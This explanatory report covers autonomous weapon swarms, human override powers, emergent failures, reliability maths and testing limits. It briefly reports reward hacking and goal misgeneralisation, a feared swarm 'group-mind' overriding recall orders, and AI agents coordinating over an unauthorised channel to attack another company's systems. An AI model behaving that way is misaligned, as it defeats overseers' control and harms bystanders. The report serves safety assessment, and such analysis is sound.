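# Unintended behaviour of autonomous weapon swarms and how to secure a human override

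## What a weapon swarm is and what a human override must do

An autonomous weapon swarm is a group of armed machines, at present mostly small drones, that exchange information and divide the work of finding and attacking targets. People choose the mission and launch the machines. Onboard software then decides at least some of the details, such as where each drone flies, which target it attacks and which drone takes over when another is lost. A human override is any means by which a person changes what the swarm does after launch. Anyone judging such a weapon before an army uses it has two worries. The swarm may attack a person or object that its commanders did not mean to attack (an unintended engagement), and the order that should prevent this may never arrive or may come from someone with no right to send it.

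### Swarm, mass and salvo

Verbruggen argued in *The Question of Swarms Control* (2019) that drones form a swarm when they communicate and coordinate with each other, so that an operator steers all or part of the group instead of flying each drone separately. She calls a group of many machines that attack at once without that coordination a "proto-swarm". Ukraine's "Spider Web" operation of June 2025 sent more than 100 drones against Russian air bases, but they were a mass of drones rather than a swarm. The operation relied heavily on human direction, according to The Cipher Brief, an American national security outlet. The experts it consulted put the minimum for a swarm at three drones.

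A preprogrammed salvo is harder to distinguish from a swarm. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which is more than 20 years old, can fly in salvoes in which the first missile attacks the highest-priority target and each later missile attacks the next. The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, reprinted from The Economist, counts this as the simplest kind of swarming. It doesn't meet the stricter definition used here, because missiles can follow a fixed ranking without communicating in flight.

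Russia's V2U attack drone is a borderline case of a swarm. Each drone has wings of a different colour, which determines its place in the queue, and a drone that sees its predecessor miss takes over the target. The drones therefore get information from one another by sight and use it to settle among themselves who takes over a target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may move before its turn and cause those behind it to do the same. This is a small example of emergent behaviour, a pattern in the group that is not contained in any single machine's rules.

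Outsiders often cannot tell whether a large group of drones is coordinating as a swarm. In March 2026 Russian military commentators described Ukrainian strikes with 300 to 400 drones over a narrow front, and The Straits Times reported only that swarms may have played a role. An observer can count the drones, but an assessor needs their software and the record of messages between them to find out whether they coordinated.

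### Who does the coordinating

In a centrally coordinated swarm, one planner gives every machine its task. Defence Industry Europe's *Fortem conducts autonomous counter-drone swarm test using AI-powered SkyDome system* describes an air-defence test in which a single SkyDome system directed five interceptors against five incoming drones. Fortem, an American company, said that no human was involved. Many roboticists would not call this a swarm, though policy discussions usually include it.

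In leader-follower coordination, a lead machine receives the plan and assigns parts of it to the machines below it, which may pass them further down.

In decentralised decision-making, there is no planner, and each machine chooses its actions using its own sensors and messages from its neighbours. The machines may reach a joint decision by voting or by bidding for tasks in an auction. Or they may only react to whatever is nearest, as starlings do in a flock, and coordination arises from those reactions.

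Verbruggen compares centrally planned swarms with decentralised ones. Central planning finds a good-enough solution quickly, and people can work out much of the swarm's behaviour beforehand, but the swarm depends on its leader and commands spread slowly. A decentralised swarm has no single point of failure and needs little bandwidth, but it is less predictable as a whole because every machine acts on local information. Writing in 2019, Verbruggen expected operational military swarms to be a few decades off. That forecast is now out of date, but her account of the trade-off does not depend on it.

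A central planner gives the operator one place to send an override order, but it also gives the enemy one place to attack. Without a central planner, the order has to reach the individual machines, because the swarm is only their collective behaviour. Verbruggen makes this point about commands in general, and cites researchers who think it may be difficult to abort a decentralised swarm's mission if the swarm starts to act dangerously.

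### How much the human decides

How much a person decides is a separate question from who coordinates the machines. A human may approve each attack, supervise attacks that go ahead unless the human intervenes, or be absent after launch. Military people call these positions "in", "on" and "out of" the loop, but they use the terms inconsistently. An official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's trials put the human "on the loop", but also said that a commander confirms the choice of target, which most people would call approval (reported in Ukrainian in InternetUA's *Bloomberg*, 2026). A more useful test is what happens if the human does nothing. The human approves attacks if the drones hold their fire, and at most supervises if they attack.

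By that test, the systems in use in Ukraine mostly still require human approval. Pasika, made by Sine Engineering of Lviv, lets drones fly themselves to a predefined area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until they receive an instruction to strike targets the operator has identified. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, but this is one user's account and doesn't measure how often the drones hit the right targets.

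Software from Swarmer, another Ukrainian firm, leaves more to the machines. In one reported use, a single operator found and picked a target with a scout drone, and two bombers then engaged it automatically. Ukrainian units had used the system more than 100 times by late 2025, with three to eight drones at a time, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Cipher Brief. The company says it has tested the system with 25. Some Ukrainian analysts think mature swarms of tens of drones are two or three years away, largely because the mesh networks over which the drones share data are hard to scale up.

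The boldest claims come from the American company Auterion (2026), which announced that on 13 January one operator in Florida had commanded three drones to destroy three targets with live warheads. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the lethal force, while software called Nemyx handled navigation, formation, target allocation and the final approach. Auterion called the setting "operationally realistic", though InternetUA reports that the targets were inflatable tanks.

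A Bloomberg reporter watched a later demonstration on a Maryland farm. The lead drone's camera showed a real tank on the operator's hand-held screen. The operator marked five spots on the tank, then lifted a red cover and pressed one button. Five drones carrying chalk instead of explosive flew the last 200 metres on their own and hit the tank one after another. The operator had chosen which parts of the tank to hit before the drones began their final run.

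Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, also says that drones with the company's technology have made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, hundreds of them with software that helps to recognise the target. A spokesperson for Ukraine's armed forces would not comment. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence about swarms, because the drones in Ukraine operate one at a time. Meier adds that a human commander currently checks every target the software selects, but that the technology could already work without this check. Whether states should allow that is a matter for the treaty talks in Geneva.

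The Pentagon's Swarm Forge programme shows why human approval matters. It brings competing companies to trials called Crucibles. *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 25 companies were selected to perform or observe at the second trial, held at Camp Blanding in Florida on 22–26 June 2026. The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, but software on some of them proposed attacks on white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area of operations. The official who described this to Bloomberg believes the software had fallen back on earlier training to pick out white Toyota Hiluxes in a desert. Human commanders refused the targets. Their approval was the only remaining safeguard, because the software had already failed to recognise the pickups as civilian and to keep its targets inside the designated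 area.

Allied armies are at an earlier stage. At the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026 on Salisbury Plain, Australian, American and British soldiers programmed drones that picked out targets in woodland by themselves, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners test drone swarm tactics* (2026).

One much-reported test shows where this series may lead, although it involved only a single drone and so is not part of the series. In January 2026 the arms maker BAE Systems Bofors and the Swedish start-up Scaleout flew a drone that detected several possible targets, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and released an explosive. Reconnaissance took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, people set the parameters of the mission, one of them pressed a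 button to start it, and a pilot stood by as a failsafe. People had also drawn the map the drone relied on, as Amir (2026) noted in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. If the pilot did nothing, the drone attacked. The test was a demonstration and no procurement order has followed, but the definition of a swarm would allow forty machines to each do the same.

### Why armies want less human input

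The most pressing military reason for autonomy is jamming, which means drowning out a radio link so that messages do not arrive. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* says that enemies in Ukraine have become skilled at blocking the signals between drones and pilots, and that swarms that run on AI can help to get around this. A drone that must wait for approval is useless if the approval cannot reach it. Scaleout's drone needed no communication to finish its mission.

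People are scarce too. Even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path. A co-chief executive of the German company Helsing, quoted by Janes, wants "less operators and more drones". He and his partners at the software firm Systematic say that their joint system could carry out missions ten times faster than one operator who flies one drone and studies the pictures afterwards. Meier wants to shorten the time from decision to impact until the enemy cannot react. These are sales claims, but the pressure behind them is real, because a side that waits for a human may lose to one that does not.

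An override requires a working link, a person with attention to spare, and enough time before impact to notice a mistake and act, but these designs are meant to rely less on all three.

### An invented example

The following sections return to one example, and both the scenario and its numbers are invented. An army launches 40 armed drones, each able to make one attack, on a 30-minute mission. One operator supervises them over a radio link that the enemy can jam. The search area contains 500 vehicles, 20 military and 480 civilian.

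The example is deliberately difficult. Only one vehicle in 25 appears to be a lawful target, and the swarm can make twice as many attacks as there are military vehicles. Even if the first 20 attacks each hit a different military vehicle, 20 armed drones would remain in an area full of civilian traffic. The invented swarm is also larger than any Swarmer says it has tested, so it represents what armies are working towards.

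### The three powers of an override

A human override covers three different powers, and an assessor who treats them as one will misjudge all of them.

The power to stop lets the operator order one machine, or the whole swarm, to cease attacking. In the invented example, the operator might send a stop order when buses of evacuees drive into the search area.

Redirecting a swarm means giving it a different target, area or task while it remains armed. Verbruggen describes four ways operators can influence a swarm. They can switch to another preprogrammed package of behaviour, change a setting such as the distance between machines, steer one machine to which the others respond, or place virtual markers that attract or repel the machines. She expects the first to be the most common on the battlefield, but notes that such a "playbook" contains only what its designers foresaw, which may not be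 what the operator now wants.

The third power is to lift limits by enlarging the search area, adding a kind of target, extending the mission beyond its 30 minutes, or letting the drones attack without approval. A commander may have a good reason to do this, such as friendly troops coming under attack just outside the boundary. But lifting limits makes the weapon more dangerous, so it is odd to think of this power as a safety feature. The order to lift them may also travel over the same channel as the stop order.

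Errors in the three powers also have different consequences, so it would be strange to protect all three with the same safeguards. A false stop order leaves 40 drones idle, which may be disastrous for soldiers relying on them. A false order to redirect sends armed drones where nobody responsible wanted them, and a false order to lift limits may expose all 480 civilian vehicles to attack.

### Two demands that can conflict

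The enemy must be unable to forge an override. Sending a false message that a machine accepts as genuine is called spoofing. The defence against it is authentication, which checks that an order comes from an authorised sender and has not been altered or replayed. The operator's own side must also be unable to misuse the override. Authentication does little to prevent this, because a commander who lifts the limits out of revenge, or turns the swarm on political opponents, sends a genuine order with a valid key.

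A measure that protects against one danger can increase the other. Suppose that in the invented example 50 officers each hold a key that lets them send any order. The enemy needs to steal only one key, or to bribe or capture one officer. If the army cuts the number of keys to three and guards them well, forging an order becomes much harder. But the three remaining holders can redirect the swarm or lift its limits, and the other 47 officers, who might have sent a stop order when they saw this happening, no longer can. Widely distributing keys that can send only a stop order would restore that protection, but it would also give the enemy more chances to steal one and ground the swarm in the middle of a battle.

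## Working out what a swarm might do that nobody intended

An assessor can't judge a stop order without knowing what it might have to stop. Engineers list a machine's possible bad behaviours through hazard analysis, which has no formula. *Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) describes it as "extreme brainstorming", in which people try to list everything that could go wrong, however implausible. The paper separates random errors, such as a broken motor, from design errors, which are much harder to find in a swarm than in a single simple robot because much of the swarm's behaviour is emergent. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* adds that engineers rarely work with self-organisation.

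A brainstorm about an armed swarm should produce at least six causes of unintended engagements.

### Sensible rules that combine badly

The classic model of a swarm is a computer simulation of birds. Each bird follows rules to stay close to the others, avoid hitting them and fly at roughly their speed, as Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* explains. A thousand of these birds on a screen look like a flock, even though none of the rules is about the flock as a whole.

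Robots can do something similar with even less information. In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield used ten small ground robots that travel towards an infrared beacon. Each robot can sense only whether the beacon's light reaches it, not which direction the light comes from. Robots in the light keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in the shade, and this small difference moves the whole group towards the beacon. The movement needs at least five robots, so a trial with three drones may not reveal what forty will do.

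The same mechanism can produce movement nobody wants. Suppose the drones in the invented example follow three rules: stay near your neighbours, avoid any place where a neighbour has just been shot down, and attack the highest-ranked target in view. Enemy guns destroy two drones above the road the military vehicles are using. The nearest drones turn away, and the others turn with them to stay close. The whole group is now above a road full of civilian traffic, where the highest-ranked target in view is a lorry. If the ranking has no minimum score, a drone attacks the lorry. Every drone has followed every rule, so an engineer who checked each drone separately would find no fault.

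Swarms can also go wrong by continuing after their task is done. Winfield and Nembrini point out that simple robots often can't detect when a task is complete. If left running, robots that have gathered scattered pucks into a pile may break it up and rebuild it elsewhere. In the invented example, once the swarm has hit every military vehicle, the remaining drones will keep looking for the next best target unless someone has written a rule that ends the search.

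### Old and conflicting information

Information sent between drones quickly goes out of date. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than 400 metres in 30 seconds. Suppose one drone in the invented example reports a military truck at a crossroads, and jamming delays the report by half a minute. By the time a second drone reaches the crossroads, the truck has gone and a civilian lorry of similar size is there. If the second drone's software relies on the report to identify the vehicle and uses the camera only for steering, the drone attacks the lorry.

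Russia's V2U drones avoid the delay by watching each other instead of exchanging messages, but their view can be blocked. If the first drone in the queue passes behind smoke, the second takes its place and heads for its target, and the third moves up behind the second. The first drone is still flying, so two drones converge on one target, and the later one may arrive when people are at the wreck trying to help.

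That sequence shows a weakness in the drones' probable design, but nobody has reported seeing it happen. The Straits Times gives no source for its account of the coloured wings. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents the role of the markings as an unconfirmed inference from images and the drones' behaviour. It also describes groups of six or seven V2Us that scatter when air defences destroy one of them and then regroup, which is close to the second rule in the invented example.

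One reported incident looks more serious. According to CSIS, seven V2Us left their planned mission in May 2025 after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, formed a circle and began coordinated attacks. CSIS interprets this as a decision by the group, but a person may have been steering. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still carried mobile-phone modems, and CSIS dates the versions without them to October and November. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports that, according to Ukrainian military intelligence, an operator can use the modem to fly the drone manually. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) attributes the claims about autonomous targeting to Ukrainian reports and adds the caveat "if these reports are true".

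Even if the seven drones did choose for themselves, their commanders may not have objected to what they did. Russia may have wanted drones that abandon a plan when they find more to attack. In that case the incident was an attack on civilians but not an unintended engagement.

### One drone's error passed on as fact

Suppose a drone's software rates a bus as 60 per cent likely to be a troop carrier. The drone sends its neighbours the label and position but not the probability. A second drone stores the report and forwards it. A third drone receives the report from both and counts two sightings, although only one drone has looked at the bus. Designers can prevent this by attaching the origin and confidence to every report, but that makes messages longer, and jamming limits how much data the drones can send.

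*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) includes a worked example with 25 delivery robots, some of which always report that they are in the delivery area, wherever they are. By the paper's measure, the swarm tolerated two robots with this fault, compared with three that could not communicate at all, so false reports did more damage than lost communication. The difference is small, and the example illustrates a set of metrics and is not a field trial.

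A false report becomes much more dangerous if an attack itself counts as evidence. When one drone attacks the bus, its neighbours may register a confirmed target and join in, or attack similar buses nearby. Let r be the average number of further wrong attacks that each wrong attack directly draws in. One initial error leads to r more attacks, those lead to r² more, and so on. For r below 1 the expected total is

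1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

Raising r from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the total from 2 to 10, so less than doubling r multiplies the expected harm by five. At r = 1 or more the sum is infinite, and only the size of the swarm limits the expected damage. In the invented example that limit is 40 attacks.

The value of r depends on design choices. If six neighbours learn of each attack and each has a 15 per cent chance of copying it without checking, r is 0.9. If requiring them to check first cuts that chance to 5 per cent, r falls to 0.3 and the expected total number of attacks falls to about 1.4.

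An average of 10 can also mislead an assessor, because most chains are short. If the number of copied attacks follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent random events, then at r = 0.9, 41 per cent of initial errors lead to no further attack and 56 per cent end with at most two wrong attacks in total. Rare, very long chains raise the average to 10. A swarm of 40 would cut off the longest chains, so its average would be somewhat below 10, but a handful of trials could still miss the danger completely.

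### Machines that half fail

A drone that fails completely may do less harm to the swarm than one that fails partially. Winfield and Nembrini analysed six faults in robots that use short-range radio to stay together, and singled out motor failure as potentially serious. A robot that cannot move but still transmits remains a member of the group, so its neighbours stay near it and it anchors the swarm. Winfield and Nembrini rate radio failure as minor because the affected robot wanders off and the others drive around it.

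The ranking would be different for a weapon. A drone with a dead radio hardly disturbs the group, but it is armed and no stop order can reach it. Winfield and Nembrini note that a lost robot on the loose may be undesirable in some circumstances. They also judge that a few broken beacon sensors have a "practically undetectable" effect on the swarm as a whole. That tolerance is useful when the job is to reach a beacon, but an operator who watches only the movement of an armed swarm might not notice that one drone's target sensor had failed.

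Bjerknes and Winfield measured the anchoring effect by disabling one or two of their ten robots and timing how long the rest took to leave the disabled ones behind. They ran each case ten times.

| Fault | Mean time to get free |
|---|---|
| Baseline: a failed robot that causes no delay | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors but working electronics | 879 seconds |
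| Two robots with dead motors but working electronics | 1,279 seconds |

The times varied a lot between runs. With two half-failed robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and even in those, up to three working robots stayed behind with the broken ones.

These trials fed into a model of how reliability changes with the size of a swarm. It starts from the chance that at least k of N robots are still working after a time t. If a single robot lasts M on average before it fails, the chance that it is still working is p = e^(−t/M), and the swarm's reliability is the sum, for every i from k to N, of

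C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N−i)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N. Bjerknes and Winfield took M as eight hours, from other researchers' records of 13 robots over two years. With ten robots and k = 5, reliability starts to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes.

That calculation, which implies that an army could make a swarm last longer by adding robots, leaves out the time lost to half-failed machines. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to travel before its last member gets clear, so the time it needs to break free grows in proportion to its size. Bjerknes and Winfield derived a figure of 87.9 seconds per robot from the 879 seconds for ten robots. They also assumed, cautiously, that a swarm can free itself only while at least 90 per cent of its robots work.

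For 40 robots the time comes to about 59 minutes. On average 4.6 robots would fail in that time, but the swarm can tolerate only four failures. The chance that it stays within this limit is about one half, which matches the reliability of 0.5 that Bjerknes and Winfield report for 40 robots. For ten robots the same calculation gives a chance of about 97 per cent.

The invented swarm also has 40 machines, but the 50 per cent figure does not apply to it. The real robots crawled about 12 centimetres a minute and had to stay in a clump, and the 90 per cent threshold is an extrapolation from trials with ten robots. Drones that don't have to stay together can't anchor one another. In both swarms, though, extra machines help only as long as the group recovers from one failure before the next occurs. A stall could lead to an unintended engagement if the drones are circling above the wrong place and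 are programmed to use their warheads before their batteries run out.

The more recent *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) found a similar pattern when it simulated sensor and motor faults in 20 to 60 per cent of the robots in swarms of five, ten and 20. Robots that got stuck in corridors blocked the others, while those that failed outside the corridors reduced traffic and let the rest move faster. The swarms coped with individual failures unless too few working robots remained or others depended on a failed one. The delivery robots in *Swarm Performance Indicators* also depend on one another, because their items have to arrive in order. That swarm cannot tolerate even one robot that is unable to deliver, since it holds up every item behind it. A V2U queue may have the same weakness.

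*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) reports that swarms kept foraging, moving through a narrow corridor and searching for casualties after losing several robots. In these experiments, a failed robot took no further part in the task, which is close to the complete failure that Bjerknes and Winfield found almost harmless. The results therefore don't show how the same swarms would cope with a robot that only partly works.

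### Tactics that nobody wrote

In machine learning, a programmer often specifies a reward and leaves the software to find behaviour that earns it. The software can score highly without achieving what the programmer wanted, which is called reward hacking. It can also pursue a goal that fitted the training but is wrong in new surroundings, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives hypothetical examples of both. One is a weapon that is rewarded for reducing the sound of gunfire and attacks building sites and fireworks. The other is a drone that should track enemy movements but follows aid convoys. The software at Camp Blanding that proposed attacks on white pickups is better evidence, if the official was right that it had fallen back on earlier training.

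A swarm can learn tactics that no single drone could carry out. Suppose engineers train the invented swarm in a simulation where every vehicle is military, and reward it for each vehicle destroyed. The drones may learn that striking the first vehicle in a column stops all the others. This harms no civilians in the simulation, but on a real road the first vehicle may be a bus with military trucks behind it, and the tactic makes the bus the most valuable target. The engineers might have written no rule against the tactic because they never thought of it.

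Klare (2024) goes much further in *The Killer Robots Are Here. It's Time to Be Worried*, fearing that swarms will invent tactics together, damage the communications used for nuclear forces, and perhaps develop a "group-mind" that overrides an instruction to return to base. The opinion piece gives no example of a swarm doing this. An ordinary mismatch between training and road conditions is enough to explain the bus example without a group mind.

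Current swarms can change their organisation without a specific instruction. In the 2026 experiments with failed robots, the trained software redistributed the tasks of searching, relaying messages and responding without retraining or special recovery rules. That is useful in a rescue, but an assessor of an armed swarm would want to know whether the authority to attack can move between machines in the same way. According to an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR, software agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July 2026 went further. They coordinated through a channel nobody had authorised while hundreds of them joined an attack on another company's systems.

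### Two swarms reacting to each other

An army can test its own swarm thoroughly and still not know how it will behave near an enemy's, because it doesn't have the enemy's software to test against. Imagine that the two swarms in the invented example are only watching each other, but both treat a fast approach as an attack. One drone swerves around a tree and heads towards an enemy drone, which rams it. The rest of the first swarm registers the loss and attacks the nearest enemy drones, and the other swarm does the same. Drones that lose their opponents may then start looking for other targets.

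A 2016 report from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, lists such inadvertent interactions among the causes of failure and labels them "flash war". The name echoes the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent in minutes. According to the official explanation, recounted in Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a program sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours, high-speed trading programs reacted, and the price collapsed.

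Investigators still dispute the cause of the crash. In 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior official at the US futures regulator said he was significantly responsible for one of the conditions that led to the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the fall worse. If the trader did exploit the predictable reactions of other people's programs, an enemy might similarly learn a swarm's rules and provoke it on purpose.

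Regulators responded with automatic "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast, and more than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Scharre sees an important limit to the analogy, because nobody can call a halt for both sides in a war. An explosion also can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a bad trade.

Other differences make the comparison less alarming. Trading programs can buy and sell repeatedly, but each drone in the invented swarm can attack only once. Drones also take time to fly, and two swarms see each other imperfectly, while every trading program reacts to the same price at once. The crash is good evidence that programs with different owners can jointly produce a result that none of the owners wanted, but it doesn't show how often armed swarms would do so. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence raised the same concern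 in 2021, when it warned of "untested complexities of interaction" between autonomous weapons, in a passage that Klare quotes.

### Normal accidents

Better engineering might remove any one of these causes. Even so, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents. These systems are complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways designers can't fully list, and tightly coupled, meaning that a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the resulting accidents "normal" because they follow from the way the system works, even if they are rare.

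His best-known case is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, which Scharre retells. Moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have shown this. Another valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator failed. All of this happened in 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Each fault was minor, and nobody had foreseen the combination.

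Scharre applies the theory to autonomous weapons. He argues that if failures are bound to happen eventually, the important question is how much damage a weapon can do before a person corrects it. That depends on its task, its surroundings and the delay before someone can act. He compares the Harpy, which searches for enemy radars for more than two and a half hours and destroys itself in its only attack, with a hypothetical autonomous drone that carries several missiles. A faulty Harpy can hit only one wrong target, while the drone could keep firing until it ran out of missiles.

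A swarm combines features of both. Each drone in the invented example has a single attack, like a Harpy. But if all 40 run the same software and copy one another's errors, they are in effect one weapon with 40 shots. Scharre points out that identical machines can all make the same mistake at once, whereas thousands of people, though they make many mistakes, are very unlikely to.

Scharre's main military example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down one British and one American aircraft in 2003 after several human and technical failures coincided. He credits the operators' ability to halt the system with preventing many more such losses. UNIDIR is less confident that operators can do this, because a complex system may contain feedback loops they don't know about.

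One good objection is that "inevitable over a long enough time" is true both of a weapon that fails every week and of one that fails once in a thousand years, and an assessor needs to know which. Scharre admits that engineers often can't predict the rate. Another is that airliners and nuclear power plants are also complex, yet he grants that accidents with them are rare and that nuclear power has become much safer since 1979, which suggests that organisations can learn. The reply is that everyone involved in running an airliner wants it to be safe, while a swarm has an enemy who looks for ways to make it fail.

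Perrow's theory also probably does not fit every swarm. Winfield and Nembrini argue that simple robots with few rules are easier to analyse than conventional machines, and that a system with emergent behaviour should in principle be no harder to validate than any other complex system. Designers can also partly control how tightly the drones are coupled. The r in the cascade formula roughly measures this coupling, and it is close to zero in a swarm where every drone must look for itself before attacking. The theory is therefore more useful as a reason to limit the damage from a failure than as a forecast that a particular swarm will fail.

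### Whether a swarm can filter out errors

Decentralisation might make a swarm safer than a single drone, because several machines can check the same target. Winfield and Nembrini say that a swarm may tolerate individual robots that actively work against the group's goal.

Requiring drones to check each other's classifications could make false alarms much rarer. Suppose each drone has a 2 per cent chance of classifying a given civilian vehicle as military, and three drones look at the vehicle independently. If any one of them may attack on its own judgement, the chance of a false alarm is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. If at least two must agree, the chance is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12 per cent, which is about 50 times lower.

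| Rule | Independent errors | All three share the same fault |
|---|---|---|
| Any one may attack | 5.9% | 2% |
| Two must agree | 0.12% | 2% |

The stricter rule need not make the swarm miss many real targets. If each drone recognises a military vehicle 90 per cent of the time, at least two out of three will recognise it 97 per cent of the time.

All of this assumes that the errors are independent. If the three drones share a fault, they are all right or all wrong, and both rules give 2 per cent. Identical software is a common point of failure. The robots in Winfield and Nembrini's own case study are all identical, although they say that a swarm has no common point of failure because it has no central controller. Scharre's example of a common failure is the Fukushima nuclear plant, where one tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators in 2011.

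Most swarms would probably fall somewhere between the two columns. Suppose that a tenth of the false alarms come from a shared cause, such as a type of van that was missing from the training images, and the rest are independent. The "two must agree" rule then gives about 0.3 per cent instead of 0.12, and the shared cause accounts for two-thirds of the remaining false alarms. Adding more drones of the same kind would hardly reduce the false alarms from that cause, but different sensors, or software trained on different images, might. Each drone would also have to classify an object before receiving the other drones' results, because otherwise one drone's error could spread to the rest.

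Voting also needs working radio links, which jamming may cut. If the software counts a missing vote as a "no", the enemy can disarm the swarm by jamming it. If each drone instead relies on its own classification of the vehicle in front of it, the chance of a false alarm rises from 0.12 per cent to 2 per cent.

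## Testing the swarm and reading the record of failures

An army has to fly the swarm or simulate it, and count what goes wrong, because an assessor can't tell from a list of possible failures how often they will happen.

Engineers usually start by testing a single drone. These trials can measure its range, how often its camera mistakes a van for a military truck, and whether it obeys a stop order sent from far away. They can't show what the drone does when two neighbouring drones send it contradictory reports. In *AERoS*, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out a similar gap in the international standards for service and industrial robots, which cover the safety of each robot but not dangers that arise only in the swarm.

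### Too many combinations to try

In the invented example, suppose that each of the 40 drones may be working, completely dead or half-failed. The swarm then has 3⁴⁰ possible states, about 12 billion billion. Most of them hardly matter, because thirty drones are unlikely to fail at once. But even if testers assume that drones only ever fail completely, and that no more than three fail on one mission, they have

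1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 = 10,701

cases to try. Flying each case once, at 30 minutes a mission, would take 223 days without a break. It would also cover only one starting formation and one pattern of traffic, with every radio link working perfectly.

The number of links between drones grows faster than the number of drones. Three drones, the number in Auterion's test with live warheads, have six one-way links between them. Forty drones have 1,560, and 1.2 million different pairs of those links could fail.

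Testers can reduce these numbers. The drones are identical, so it makes no difference whether the fifth or the seventeenth fails, provided the two are in equivalent positions. But an engineer has to judge which positions are equivalent, and if that judgement is wrong, testers may never fly the dangerous case. UNIDIR lists "insufficient testing" and "testing/validation impossible" as separate possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons.

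### What a clean record proves

Testers can't try everything, so they fly a sample of missions and hope that none goes wrong. Statisticians have a simple rule for how much testers can conclude from a record without failures.

Suppose the swarm fails on a fraction p of its missions, and that one mission has no influence on the next. The chance of n missions in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The rule looks for the value of p at which a clean record would be a surprise, with a chance of only 5 per cent:

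(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three says that after n independent trials with no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Three hundred missions without a failure are thus consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1 per cent, or ten failures in the next 1,000 missions. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 missions are too few to show it.

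| Clean missions | Failure rate still possible | Failures in the next 1,000 missions at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 630 |
| 30 | 10% | 100 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

The first row uses the exact formula because the shortcut fails for very small samples. The last row would need 120,000 individual drone flights in the invented example, so armies will want to do most of this testing in simulation.

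Counting drones instead of missions can understate the risk, because drones that run the same software and copy one another are nowhere near independent. Three hundred missions with 40 drones each make 12,000 drone flights. If none of them ended in a wrong attack, the rule would put the rate below 0.025 per cent per flight, or at most ten wrong attacks in the next 1,000 missions. Counted by mission, the same record is consistent with up to ten bad missions in the next 1,000. All 40 drones might attack the wrong thing on each of those missions, so the worst case is 400 wrong attacks.

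If the swarm fails during the trials, testers can still calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. One failure in 300 missions raises that bound from 1 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. But the engineers will then repair the fault, and a swarm running the repaired software is, strictly speaking, a new swarm with no record. How much of the old record still counts depends on how well the engineers understand what they changed. A company that updates its drones every few weeks may never build up a long record for any one version.

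The rule also assumes that future missions resemble the trials, but an enemy will try to make them different. Suppose the invented swarm's software mistakes lorries with one unusual pattern of tarpaulin for rocket launchers, and such a lorry turns up by chance on one mission in 10,000. There would be a 97 per cent chance of completing 300 trial missions without seeing this error. An enemy who discovers it can put that tarpaulin on lorries along every road to draw the drones away from its own vehicles. The failure rate would then rise from one in 10,000 missions to almost every mission, without any change to the swarm.

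More random trials are a poor remedy. The testers have to look for the worst conditions on purpose, as the enemy will.

### Letting a computer look for the flaws

Software companies already do this with fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program repeatedly with altered inputs until something breaks. Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, applied the idea to simulated swarms of 5, 10 and 15 delivery drones that had to fly past an obstacle. Earlier work they cite had exposed logic flaws by introducing an outside drone into a swarm. Their tools instead gave one drone a false position and checked whether a different drone crashed. Such a crash reveals a flaw in the swarm's rules, because the drone that crashed had its own correct position.

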